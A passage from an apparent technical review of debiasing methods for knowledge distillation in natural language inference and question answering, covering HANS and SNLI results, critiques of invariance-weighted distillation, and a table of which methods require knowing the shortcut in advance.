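| DeBERTa-v3 | Variants, weighted | 84.7 | 61.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | Ordinary distillation | 81.9 | 51.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | Variants, equal weights | 82.5 | 52.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Variants, weighted | 83.2 | 55.0 | 80.6 |

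The full method gained 9.1 points on HANS with DeBERTa and 3.3 with Qwen. With DeBERTa, the variants produced about 95 percent of the gain, and the half-point from the weights is smaller than the variation between runs. The weights contributed more with Qwen, adding 2.2 points on HANS and 3.6 on SNLI.

The weights do little for DeBERTa partly because they barely differ. At the setting used for MNLI, τ = 1, the average weight before rescaling was 0.87 and none was below 0.5. The measure of disagreement has a maximum, so an example's weight cannot fall close to zero even if the teacher's predictions keep changing. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 training examples, HANS accuracy was 53.9 percent with almost equal weights and 53.4 percent at the usual setting.

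Kannangara and Dutta also prove that weighting reduces the influence of spurious features on the student's training, but the proof assumes that the teacher's spurious responses vary randomly and average to zero over the variants of an example. They say this assumption excludes systematic dataset bias, and the overlap shortcut is a bias of that kind. If a teacher predicted entailment from overlap and every variant kept the overlap high, its answers would be perfectly consistent and the example would receive full weight. The low-overlap variants reduce this risk on MNLI, but the researchers included them only because they already knew about the shortcut.

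It is also hard to tell why the variants help. They make the training set several times larger, and the researchers trained for three epochs with or without them, so the student with variants trained for many more steps. The extra steps can themselves improve HANS accuracy. A fairer baseline would train on the original sentences for the same number of steps, and training a small model on the variants without a teacher would show whether the teacher is necessary.

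On natural language inference, the gains carried over from HANS to SNLI. On question answering, DeBERTa's F1 score rose from 28.2 to 52.1 percent on questions from a different source but fell from 70.6 to 51.4 percent on questions like those in the training set. Plain distillation on the variants had almost the same effect, so the variants caused this trade-off, not the weights.

### Knowing the shortcut in advance

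Several of these methods need a developer who already knows what the shortcut is:

| Method | Does the developer need to know the shortcut? |
|---|---|
| Product of experts | Usually, to build the biased model, though a tiny model can replace it |
| Confidence regularisation | Yes, in Utama and colleagues' version |
| Sample-wise smoothing | No |
| Minority upsampling | No |
| Unlabelled overlap pairs | Yes |
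| Better data (Cheng and colleagues) | Partly, to choose what to filter or balance |
| Stepwise distillation, copied weights | No, apart from any debiasing of the teacher |
| Last-layer transplant | A few validation examples need labels for the cue |
| Invariance-weighted distillation | Partly, to choose the variants |

A method that needs no such knowledge during training may still need it when the developer chooses which version of the student to keep. Stacey and Rei did not stop training early in their HANS experiments, because they expected accuracy on MNLI's validation data to fall as accuracy on HANS rose. A developer who chose by validation accuracy alone might therefore discard the more robust student. Du and colleagues avoided this problem when they chose α. They used the loss variance to split ordinary development data into easy and hard examples, and compared the model's accuracy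 on the two parts.
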